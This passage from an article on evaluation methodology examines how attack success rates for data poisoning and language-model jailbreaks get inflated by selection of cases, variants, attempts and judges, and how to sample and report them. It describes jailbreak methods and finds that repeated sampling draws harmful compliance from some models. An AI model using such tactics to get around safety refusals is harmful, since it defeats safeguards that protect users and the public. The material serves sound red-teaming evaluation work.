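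That contrast is a selected result too. Xu and colleagues use 47.28% to show how far the rate falls for certain target classes, but they found almost no gap for dogs with the same amount of poison. The two groups are also extremes, each a twentieth of the test images in its class. Compared with the average of 78.94% for the first 100 aeroplanes, choosing the least stable images raises the rate by about 15 points, and choosing the most stable lowers it by about 32.

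A classifier often gets unstable images wrong even without poisoning, and these errors can count as attack successes. However, a clean model gives only one answer per image, so at most one of the nine wrong classes can count as a success without poisoning. Clean errors can therefore contribute at most 11 points, and the gap for aeroplanes is more than four times as large.

A further experiment removes this problem almost entirely. The team adapted a pretrained model instead of training one from scratch, and used only images that the clean model had classified correctly at the end of all 100 training runs. They tried two other attacks, feature collision and bullseye polytope:

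| Attack on the adapted model | Most stable images | Least stable images |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

Both gaps are large even though the clean model handled all of these images correctly. Feature collision is the more worrying example for readers of small studies, because a team that tested it on unstable images would see it succeed more than a quarter of the time, while it almost never works on stable images.

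Poisoning more of the training data doesn't necessarily make hard targets easy to attack. In one test with ten images in each group, the attack succeeded on 70.0% of trials with the least stable images when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. On the most stable images, it reached 72.5% with 5% poisoned, fifty times as much. As the poisoned share rose from 1% to 5%, the success rate on the most stable images varied between 64% and 78% without rising steadily. With only ten images per group, the exact figures could easily be different for another ten.

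The stability score is less useful for ordinary targets than the extremes suggest. On 200 randomly chosen targets from one class, its correlation with the success rate was −0.144 for the attack used on the aeroplanes and −0.511 for bullseye polytope, so it accounted for about 2% and 26% of the variation. The correlation is probably weak because most images in a random sample have fairly similar scores and few have extreme ones. The targets still differ in how easy they are to attack, and a team can find the easy ones by trying the attack first.

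There is less evidence for other models and datasets. With a different classifier, VGG-13, and two choices of wrong class, the original attack succeeded in 9% and 22% of trials on the most stable CIFAR-10 images and in every trial on the least stable. On TinyImageNet, where the score had failed to predict difficulty, one comparison was reversed, with success rates of 66% for the most stable images and 25% for the least stable. All these rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each is based on about four images with eight trials apiece. That is too few images for either the large VGG-13 difference or the TinyImageNet reversal to be strong evidence.

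Difficulty also varies between whole groups of targets. In the 72,000 attacks on photographs, even the hardest wrong class for cats had an average success rate of 92%, while the easiest for aeroplanes reached only 74%. Both figures leave out pairs where the clean model already gave the attacker's answer. The team links this difference to the classifier's ordinary accuracy on each class, which was among the lower figures for cats (82.66%) and dogs (85.73%). A small study whose targets all happen to be cats therefore selects easy cases, even if it draws the cats at random.

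Xu and colleagues criticize studies that choose targets at random, and they want evaluators to test the hardest targets instead. That is a separate complaint from cherry-picking. An average over random targets may hide large differences between them, but it is a sound estimate of how well the attack works on a typical target, which a study of hand-picked easy targets doesn't provide.

### Requests that were never clearly harmful

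For language models, the best-documented problem is a set of test requests that the models would often have answered without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues wrote the 160 requests to compare 17 jailbreak methods, and Chouldechova and colleagues later re-examined them. The set has ten requests for each of 16 categories, such as adult content and political activities, which Chu and colleagues drew from the usage policies of large AI companies. Complying with any of the requests was supposed to violate a policy.

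Chu and colleagues had also tried the requests unmodified, with one response each. Their judge counted between 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) and 52% (Vicuna 7B) of each model's responses as successful attacks. In a few categories, this baseline rate reached 80% to 94%.

A baseline this high makes an attack look better than it is. Suppose a jailbreak is reported to succeed on 60% of the requests against a model with a baseline of 31%. If the model still answers everything it answered before, the jailbreak has overcome 29 of every 69 refusals, or 42%. Against a model with a baseline of 52%, the same 60% would mean that it overcame 8 of every 48, or 17%. (Some jailbreaks garble requests that the model would otherwise have answered, so the real numbers could be higher.)

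A high baseline could mean that the models are unsafe and will help with undisguised harmful requests, or that the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many harmless ones. Under adult content, for example, one asks for tips on using adult dating apps and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A helpful answer to either would not violate any reasonable reading of the companies' policies.

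They compared each of the ten requests in the political activities category with OpenAI's policy. Complying would clearly violate the policy for one request and clearly would not for two, while the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had singled out this category, reporting that jailbreaks reached success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Each request accounts for 10 percentage points, so at most 10 of those 80 points can come from the clear violation and 20 from the two clear non-violations. At least 50 must come from borderline requests.

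It is harder to say how much this inflated the results overall. The count covers ten of the 160 requests, and other categories may be better or worse. Deciding which requests are borderline also depends on how one reads the policy's wording, and another reader might classify some requests differently. But the count would have to be badly wrong for the 80% to accurately measure how often jailbreaks make these models break the rule.

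Borderline requests resemble near-boundary images. A model probably has only a weak tendency to refuse them, if any, so a slight rewording or a second try can be enough to get an answer. Their success probability s in the formula is therefore high. A request list that contains many of them also gives them a large w compared with the requests that real attackers care about, which raises the reported rate for the same reason that doubtful photographs do.

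The comparison fails because an image's margin is measured from the classifier's own boundary, whereas a request is borderline with respect to a written policy. Experimenters can estimate the margin without asking anyone's opinion, but people can disagree about where the policy's line should be. The model's behaviour also need not match the policy. It may refuse a harmless question about election law every time and readily answer something that the policy plainly forbids. The closest equivalent to a margin for a request is how often the model complies with it unmodified, and that rate can be low for a borderline request and high for a clearly harmful one.

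The successes also differ in whether they are real errors. When a small change makes a classifier call a dog a cat, the classifier is wrong, however close the photograph was to the decision boundary. A study that selects such photographs counts real errors but chooses cases where they are common. When a model answers a question about dating apps, it may have made no error, and the answer should not then count as a success. If such questions are wrongly labelled harmful, a team could draw requests from the list at random and still report too high a rate.

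## Favourable settings, variants and repeated attempts

A team that draws its cases fairly can still report a success rate that the attack won't reach under other conditions. The team also chooses which model to attack, how to train it, which variant of the attack to run and how many attempts to allow. If it picks the combination that works best, the rate may be accurate for that combination but far too high for most others.

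### Favourable settings

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how much the setting matters in data poisoning. They re-created the original tests of four published attacks. Two of them, feature collision and convex polytope, are meant to change the model's answer for a single target image. The other two, the clean-label and hidden-trigger backdoor attacks, are meant to change it for any image the attacker has added a small patch to.

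The team drew its targets at random, so hand-picked cases can't explain the results. In the original settings, the attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. The team then changed the setup one component at a time:

| Attack | Original setting | Ordinary training | ResNet-18 | Model adapted from other data | Model unknown to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
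| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% | 100% | 16% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 2% | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 25% | 2% |

"Ordinary training" means rescaling the pixel values, training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images (data augmentation), and using SGD, a standard training algorithm. Most practitioners already did these things. The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used a different algorithm, Adam. With Adam and the other two changes, these attacks succeeded in 42% and 37% of trials respectively, so most of the drop occurred before the switch to SGD. For convex polytope with SGD, the paper's main text gives 19% and its appendix gives 12%, but both are far below the original 88%.

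Convex polytope's rate did not change in the ResNet-18 column because its original test had already used ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. Feature collision had the highest rate of the four in the original settings and the lowest on ResNet-18. Each rate in the table has a standard error of up to about 5 points. The clean-label backdoor's drop from 86% to 80% could therefore be chance, but feature collision's drop from 92% to 4% is too large to be.

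A setting that is less favourable to one attack can suit another. Convex polytope did better than in its original test when the team adapted a model trained on a separate collection of images. With 1% of the data poisoned in each case, increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images cut convex polytope's success rate from 100% to 26% but raised the clean-label backdoor's from 6% to 92%. A team could therefore have made either attack look much better than the other by choosing the size of the training set.

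The original papers also tested a narrow selection of cases. Those on feature collision and convex polytope, for example, used fixed pairs of classes. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested those pairs, feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 92% for random pairs, and convex polytope succeeded in 83%, compared with 88%. The choice of classes had therefore not inflated these two results, and a reviewer who checked only for easy cases would have missed the real problem.

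The setting also mattered in later tests. Xu and colleagues used the benchmark that Schwarzschild's team had built, so feature collision's 28% on the least stable images also comes from a model adapted from other data. Even against easy targets, the attack did not regain the success rate it had in its original setting. *Witches' Brew*, a newer attack also known as gradient matching, succeeded in 79% of their trials on aeroplanes, compared with 45% in the 2021 benchmark, although both teams trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with 1% of the data poisoned. The choice of aeroplanes probably doesn't explain the higher rate, because they were harder targets than cats in the newer tests. The teams trained for different lengths of time, 40 passes through the data against 200, but the two results alone aren't enough to tell whether this was the cause.

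Data augmentation remains a problem for newer attacks. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) reports a significant drop in success when the victim's augmentation differs from the attacker's. An experimenter who plays both attacker and victim can use the same augmentation for both without noticing that this is an assumption.

Evasion attacks have favourable settings too. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviews 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker can't see. It points out that causing any wrong answer is much easier than causing a particular one, and that ordinary classifiers are easier to attack than those trained to resist. Success rates in the easy settings can be so high that they hardly distinguish one attack from another, and they are a poor guide to performance in the harder settings.

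### The best of many variants

Most jailbreaks have adjustable parts, such as the template for the prompt or the number of rounds of conversation. Papers often report the success rate for the combination that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that they should report the distribution over all the combinations tested. They propose publishing the rate for every variant, together with two summary measures:

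- variant sensitivity, which is (best rate − mean rate) / best rate, so it is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one of them works;
- union coverage, which is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded.

They tried this on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. One of their attacks, PAIR, has another language model revise the prompt over several rounds. They ran it in nine variants, combining three templates with one, two or three rounds. The other, bijection learning, teaches the target model a code through examples. They ran it in 36 variants, combining six levels of encoding with six different numbers of examples.

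| Attack and model | Best variant | Mean of variants | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

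For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the best variant's success rate is five times the mean. That variant succeeded on 81% of requests for Mistral-7B, but on only 37% for Qwen3-0.6B and 1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The mean is harder to interpret than the best rate because variants have no natural population. Cases exist independently of the study, but the experimenters choose which variants go into the average. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the mean of 39.7% includes variants that stopped after one or two rounds. Among the three-round variants, the mean is 59% and the sensitivity falls from 0.43 to 0.14. Much of the original sensitivity therefore reflects the number of rounds rather than the template.

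The full results for bijection learning show a more serious problem with the 81%. By the paper's own definition, the best variant on each of the three models leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it doesn't encode the request. Among the variants that do change some letters, the highest rates are 28% on Mistral-7B, 4% on Qwen3-0.6B and 8% on Llama-3.1-8B. The 81% is therefore closer to a baseline rate than to a result for the attack. Readers can see this only because Maple and colleagues published the rate for every variant, which supports their proposal better than either summary measure does.

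Maple and colleagues consider the objection that studies should report the best variant's success rate because a real attacker would use that variant. They agree that this rate is meaningful and want to supplement it with other figures. The best rate describes an attacker who already knows which variant to use and uses only that one. Someone attacking an unfamiliar model would need further attempts to find the best variant. A defender also needs to know about the requests that the best variant misses. On Mistral-7B, PAIR's other templates succeeded on another 19% of the requests.

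They also recognise that large attacks have too many variants to test them all, so they ask authors to report only the ones they tested. A team that picked the best of several variants has usually run the others already, so reporting those results takes little extra work. The results still cover only the variants that the team thought to try.

### The best of many attempts

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

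1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and about 98% for 392. The attack is equally effective per attempt in all three cases. A study that counts a request as a success if any attempt works can therefore report almost any rate by changing K, as long as p isn't zero.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and using the average p gives too high a rate when requests differ. Suppose the average is 1% because a tenth of the requests have a 10% chance of success and the rest have none. One attempt per request gives a 1% success rate, but 392 attempts give 10%, not the 98% calculated from the average, because nine tenths of the requests never succeed. Converting a rate measured with one attempt into a rate for many attempts therefore requires some information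 about how p varies. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities.

Union coverage also rises partly because each variant is another attempt. With three rounds, PAIR's three templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests for Mistral-7B. If each template's successes had fallen on requests at random, at least one template would have worked on 93% of them (1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31). Chance overlap would therefore produce a union at least as large as the measured 88%, which Maple and colleagues interpret as evidence that the templates work on different requests. Running the best template three times would show how much of the gain comes from having different templates.

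Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison between attacks that had very different numbers of attempts per request (K). Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an established attack. Their method collected 392 responses to each request, eight from each of 49 sampling configurations, and a scoring model picked the one that went to the judge. The established attack got a single response per request. The two percentages therefore measure different things and can't show which attack is more effective. As a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established attack 392 attempts too, using prompts from along its 500 optimisation steps.

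They then checked whether the sampling configurations themselves made the models more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had claimed. The average success rate for single responses hardly changed with temperature, except at the highest settings. But the success rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature, because many requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small one. A 5% chance per response becomes a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 responses. Most of the apparent vulnerability came from combining varied responses with many attempts.

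An attack with a large attempt budget should therefore have to outperform simply repeating the request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times without modification, and 83% succeeded at least once, compared with 31% in the single-response baseline. In the original comparison, the best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges differed, many of the requests were not clearly harmful, and Chouldechova's team used an unusually high temperature of 2.0. So the experiment doesn't prove that the jailbreaks were useless, but comparing them with a single plain response made them look much better than they were.

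In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 clearly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times, unmodified. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. None of the requests succeeded with one response each, but with 100 responses each, a language model acting as judge counted at least one success for 50% of them. If the requests were all equally difficult, a 0.7% chance of success per response would be enough to produce that rate. The researchers see this as a warning about safety as well as measurement, since a model that refuses once may comply later.

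Their main experiment compared eight jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests. On Vicuna-7B, changing the budgets reversed the order of two attacks:

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Original budget | Success rate | Changed budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 1 response | 32% | 5 responses | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches of up to 5 rounds | 64% | 1 search of up to 5 rounds | 16% |

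Rewriting went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. Some of this change is due to the number of responses, but rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. If every request had a 32% chance per attempt, the simple formula predicts that DeepInception would reach 85% after five attempts. Its actual rate was lower, so some requests probably had a much lower chance than others. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the team tested each attack on only 50 requests and did not repeat the complete experiment.

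Comparing attacks at the same number of attempts may still be unfair. Rewriting needs extra calls to the model to revise prompts, and the limit of five responses doesn't include them. In the tests of evasion attacks by Suya and colleagues, one attack did slightly worse than another when each ran for 100 steps. It did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images, because it was nearly twice as fast and could take more steps. An attacker with limited time who relied on the comparison by steps would have chosen the wrong attack.

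Success on at least one attempt is also a poor measure of reliability. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if all K attempts succeed, which happens with probability p^K if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. For p = 0.5 and five attempts, the rate is 97% if one success is enough and 3% if all five must succeed. The 97% figure is relevant only to an attacker who can keep trying, because someone who has one chance to use a prompt needs it to work reliably.

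### Selecting the judge's mistakes

Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes. With one response per request, the expected reported success rate is 1%. With 50 responses per request and independent mistakes, it is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. This is the same formula as for real successes, with the judge's false-alarm rate in place of p. A judge that looks accurate on individual responses can therefore be unsuitable for a study that keeps the best of many responses.

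Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight jailbreaks with three judges. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A small trained classifier estimates how risky a response is. The third judge, a larger language model called Qwen3-30B, scores whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. For an attack that translates requests into less common languages, the three judges counted 144, 94 and 4 successes out of 150, or 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%. The attack ranked first of the eight by keyword matching and by the classifier, and last by Qwen3-30B.

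The team looked at the 50 responses that a scoring model had selected for this attack on Vicuna-7B. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, so keyword matching counts it as a success, though it gives the attacker nothing new. The attack had four chances per request to produce a response like this, one for each language.

No judge was the strictest on every attack. The trained classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while Qwen3-30B counted 56 out of 150. Without independent labels for each response, it's unclear which judge was wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues had not validated Qwen3-30B for this task. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for a persuasion-based attack, which had the highest average success rate, 52.7%, when Qwen3-30B judged it, but only 6.7% when the classifier did. Using the same model to write and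 judge an attack may raise its measured success rate, but these figures alone don't establish that this happened here.

The effect of selection is clearest in the experiment with unmodified requests. After 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read responses by hand and estimated the rate at about 42%. Some responses that passed the weaker checks were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The manual estimate was informal and had no written criteria, but it suggests that about half of the 100% rate came from judging errors and the rest from real lapses by the model.

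*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined automatic judges on a larger scale, with human labels for 6,642 responses. The researchers ran five attacks on four models and sent people only the responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated 5,205 of them harmless, or 78%. (The text swaps the percentages for harmless and harmful responses, but its description of the scores fits these counts.) False alarms accounted for an especially large share of the apparent successes of Best-of-N, an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

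The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced subset of these responses and found them only slightly more accurate than chance on average. Every response in the set had already passed one judge, so the set contained few clear refusals, which are common and easy to classify. The four judges would probably do better on a random sample of responses. But a study that keeps the highest-scoring response for each request selects responses in much the same way, so the low accuracy may be more relevant to it than a judge's published accuracy.

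The paper recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its claimed successes that people confirm. If the judge counts successes on 80 of 100 requests and people confirm half of a random sample of them, the corrected rate is 40%. The precision has to come from the same attack, model and number of attempts as the reported rate, because all three affect the number of false alarms. The corrected rate leaves out any real successes that the judge missed.

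Another recommendation is to collect several apparent successes for each request instead of relying on one. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate and 50 responses, requiring two would cut the false success rate from 39.5% to 8.9%. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because a judge that misclassifies one response to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones. Requiring two would also exclude real successes that occurred only once in 50 attempts, which still count for an attacker who needs only one working response.

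## Deciding the claim and drawing the cases

A team should decide what it wants to claim before it picks any cases, because cases that suit one claim can be useless for another. For example, twenty images near the model's decision boundary can show that an attack is possible, and a real attacker might pick exactly those images, but they are a bad sample for estimating how often the attack works in general.

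### What the study is meant to show

One chosen case is enough to show that an attack is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism, since it finds examples of unwanted behaviour without claiming to measure how common they are. A research team may use the easiest case it can find for this purpose, as long as it says so. It still has to check that the model gave the right answer before the attack and that the judge hasn't made a mistake. However, one success on one case supports almost no claim about how often the attack works, because the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

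An average success rate describes an attacker who gets a random target instead of choosing one, so estimating it requires cases drawn at random from the population.

Many attackers have some choice over the case they attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attackers by where their starting point comes from. Some can submit anything that serves their purpose, such as any piece of malware that still works. Others have to work with what they are given. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match, for example, has to get that particular match past the copyright filter. The same distinction, which the paper traces to earlier research on spam, separates a spammer who wants to get any message through a filter from one who needs to deliver a particular message.

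If the attacker can choose which cases to attack, the study may use easy ones, but finding them is then part of the attack, and the team has to count the effort that takes.

To claim that an attack works on any target the attacker is given, a team has to test hard cases. An average success rate of 80% doesn't support this claim, because the attack might always work on four fifths of the targets and never on the rest.

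### Easy targets or hard ones

Researchers disagree about which cases an evaluation should use. Suya, Evans and Tian argued for easy cases in a 2018 poster, *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*. One of their examples is insurance fraud with altered medical images, where each success is worth money and each query to the classifier risks detection. This attacker wants a batch of successes with as few queries as possible and doesn't care which images produce them.

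They tested the idea on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats, which the attack had to make the classifier label as "ship". An attack called AutoZoom used an average of 4,263 queries per photograph, but the number varied widely, and roughly 180 photographs reached the limit of 10,000 queries without a success. The researchers then ranked the photographs by the probability that the classifier gave to "ship" before any attack. The top 50 needed, on average, 3.7% as many queries as photographs taken in random order. This was only 1.5 times as many as the best possible choice of photographs, which an attacker could not identify until after the attacks.

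It is unclear from the poster whether these query counts include the queries used for ranking, but the difference hardly matters here. Ranking takes one query per photograph, which is 500 in total, or ten for each of the 50 successes. If random search takes about 4,263 queries per photograph, 3.7% of that is about 158, and adding ten would not change the conclusion.

Ranking the cases can also take nearly all of the queries. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) used a pool of 1,000 photographs to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks. Ten successes took an average of 25,005 queries when they attacked the photographs in random order and 1,070 when they started with the easiest. The 1,070 probably includes one query to rank each of the 1,000 photographs, which leaves about 70 for the attacks. A study that reported only those 70 would have understated the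 total by a factor of about 15.

The same ranking was much less useful on ImageNet. From a pool of 100 photographs, the first success took 32,490 queries with ranking and 22,178 without it. Reaching ten successes took 39% fewer queries with ranking, but the researchers describe the overall improvement as small. They suspect that ImageNet classifiers fit natural photographs so closely that their scores on those photographs are a poor guide to how many queries an attack will need. How much an attacker gains from choosing cases therefore depends on how well they can identify the easy ones.

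Ranking images to find the easy ones can take more queries than it saves. In the worked example with 1,000 images, an attacker who wants 20 successes has to try about 67 random images, but only about 22 if they can identify the ones near the boundary. Suppose that ranking takes one query per image and each try takes 100. Ranking first then uses about 3,200 queries in total, compared with 6,700 for random order. If each try takes only 10 queries, ranking first uses about 1,200 and random order 670, so the attacker would do better to try images in random order.

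A study of an attacker who chooses cases should therefore report the total effort needed to get a given number of successes from a pool of a given size. The pool still has to be a fair sample of what the attacker could obtain, and the ranking rule has to use only information the attacker would have. The method in the poster, for example, needs the classifier's probabilities, which some services don't reveal.

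Xu and colleagues argue for testing on the hardest targets instead. In their view, "security guarantees are inherently worst-case", and an attack that succeeds only on easy targets does not reflect the real threat. They recommend ranking the test set by how stable each prediction is during ordinary training, then reporting the success rate on the hardest few per cent. They measure stability by the share of predictions that are correct or, for images with no known label, the share that went to the most common class. Among the fifth of CIFAR-10 test images that scored highest on this second measure, the most common class was correct for 99.55%.

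One advantage of this ranking is that it doesn't require running the attack. If a team instead called an image hard because the attack had failed on it once, some of its hard cases would be images on which the attack failed by chance. In the worked example, the attack fails on about 700 of the 1,000 images on the first try, and would succeed on about 20% of those on a second try.

A success rate for the hardest few per cent of cases depends on the cutoff the team chooses, and it doesn't estimate the rate for the population. It also depends on a measure of difficulty that worked for CIFAR-10 but not consistently for TinyImageNet. But hard cases are the most informative for testing the claim that an attack works on any target, because a single target on which it reliably fails refutes the claim.

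A worst-case test of a defence uses the cases that are easiest to attack, not the hardest. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, discuss defences meant to hide whether a person's record was in a model's training data. They imagine one that protects everyone except one person, whose presence in the data it always reveals. In a test on 50,000 records, an attack could do better than guessing by at most 1/50,000, or 0.002 percentage points. Adding more protected people to the test would make the defence look even better, but it would still expose that one person.

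Aerni and colleagues therefore test defences on the most vulnerable records, by inserting records that imitate them. They found that earlier evaluations of five published defences had underestimated leakage by an order of magnitude, partly because they averaged results and partly because they used weak attacks. Xu and colleagues similarly advise defenders to find the easiest targets and protect those first.

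So the poster and Xu's team are mostly answering different questions. They do disagree about what a realistic attacker is like, which depends on the application. A fraudster with thousands of scans can choose among them, but someone who wants a camera to misidentify one particular person cannot. If a team has no particular attacker in mind, a random draw is the best default. It gives an unbiased average, and a large enough draw also includes easy and hard cases that readers can examine separately. This would partly address the complaint in Suya and colleagues' 2023 review that evaluations usually rely on success rates and ignore how success varies across examples and tasks.

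### Drawing the cases at random

For an average success rate, the team can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the case population and every exclusion, with the reason for it. "Photographs in the ImageNet validation set that this classifier labels correctly" is a usable population. "Natural images" isn't, because nobody could list them.
2. Set aside the development cases, along with anything nearly identical to them.
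3. List the remaining eligible cases in a fixed order. For a targeted attack on a classifier, each entry is an image paired with a wrong class.
4. Shuffle the list with a random number generator, record the seed (the starting number that makes the shuffle repeatable), and take cases from the top.
5. Fix the version of the attack, the settings, the attempt budget and the judge before running any of the drawn cases.
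6. Run the attack on every drawn case, and include every one in the denominator.

For jailbreaks, the hardest part is listing the cases to draw from, because no complete list of harmful requests exists. A company can draw from requests its users have sent. Outside researchers usually have to use a published collection, so their result applies to that collection. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking that an answer to each request would break the rule in question. The team should do this before the draw, because knowing that the attack failed on a request may make the request seem harmless.

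Setting development cases aside changes the population slightly. Suppose the team developed its attack on 20 of the 100 near-boundary images in the worked example. The true rate for the remaining 980 images is 28.8% instead of 30%, a small difference that is worth accepting to test on fresh cases. If the team used most of the easy images, the difference would be larger, and the team would have to limit its claim to the remaining images.

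A recorded seed lets other people repeat the draw, but it doesn't prove that the team drew only once. The team could have tried several seeds and kept the set that looked most promising. In the worked example, if a team tested ten random sets of 20 images and reported only the best result, it could expect a success rate of about 46%. Using a seed that the team can't choose freely, such as the date it registered its plan, makes this kind of selection harder.

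Shuffling the whole list also makes replacements simple. If a drawn case is ineligible under the written rules, the team replaces it with the next one on the list and records the change. If the team gets more funding, it can extend the study by continuing down the list. But it should not use the success rate to decide whether to continue, since it could then stop when the rate happens to be high.

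The team also needs a rule for runs that crash. It could allow one restart, for example, and count a second crash as a failure. If some outcomes are still missing, the team can report the lowest and highest possible success rates. With 6 successes, 12 failures and 2 missing outcomes, the success rate in the sample is between 30% and 40%. Dropping the missing cases would give 33% and hide that uncertainty.

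Fixing the judge means recording its exact version and instructions and planning to check its accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack where it differs. They cite a report that two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

The team should keep every response and verdict, as well as the totals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that later corrections are often impossible without such detailed records, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs weren't enough.

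### How many cases

With a small random sample, chance error can still be large, so the success rate needs an interval. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible result. If the true success rate is p, the attack succeeds on all n cases with probability pⁿ. When all n succeed, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the p that makes this probability 2.5%, which is 0.025^(1/n). For five successes in five cases, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/5), or about 48%.

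When there are both successes and failures, the lower limit is the true success rate that would produce a result at least this high 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate that would produce a result at least this low 2.5% of the time.

| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
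| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

Five successes out of five are compatible with an attack that fails more than half the time. Even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a failure rate of 17%. It takes 72 successes in 72 random cases to bring the lower confidence limit on the success rate to 95%.

In the worked example, the interval for 18 out of 20 excludes the true rate of 30%. The interval is correct about chance error, since 18 or more successes would have had a probability of less than 1 in 25 million if the team had drawn its 20 images at random. But the team took all 20 from near the boundary, and the interval doesn't allow for that.

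A common shortcut is the normal approximation, which puts the 95% interval at p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the observed rate. For 18 out of 20, it gives 77% to 103%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both problems on a real 20-question language model benchmark.

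They also tested the approximation on simulated evaluations with known true rates, in sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also did badly in small samples. The Wilson interval worked well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every true rate as equally likely.

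Bowyer and colleagues prefer these two methods to the exact interval, which is wider than necessary. For 18 out of 20, both give about 70% to 97%, only slightly narrower than the exact interval. The exact interval is still a reasonable choice for small attack studies because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval can fall short of 95% for some rates, especially near 0% or 100%. The exact and Wilson intervals are both much better than the normal approximation.

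The approximation is good enough for planning. If the true rate is near 50%, about 100 random cases give a margin of roughly 10 percentage points on either side, and about 400 give 5 points. A team that can run only 20 cases will have a margin of about 20 points, which is enough to distinguish an attack that usually works from one that seldom does, but not to rank two similar attacks.

To compare two attacks, the team should run both on the same drawn cases, so that some of the differences in difficulty between cases cancel out. Bowyer and colleagues recommend an analysis that accounts for this pairing, since it gives a narrower interval when the same cases tend to be easy for both attacks.

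### Sampling by margin

A random draw of 20 images from the worked example will include, on average, about two near the boundary, and may include none. To measure the attack separately on easy and hard images, the team can divide the population into strata by margin and draw at random from each.

Suppose it draws 20 images from each of the three strata and gets the expected results:

| Stratum | Share of population | Successes | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
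|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 0.1 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| Middle | 0.3 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| Far | 0.6 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |

The raw success rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%, which is too high because the sample has too many near-boundary images. To correct it, the team multiplies each stratum's rate by its share of the population:

0.1 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

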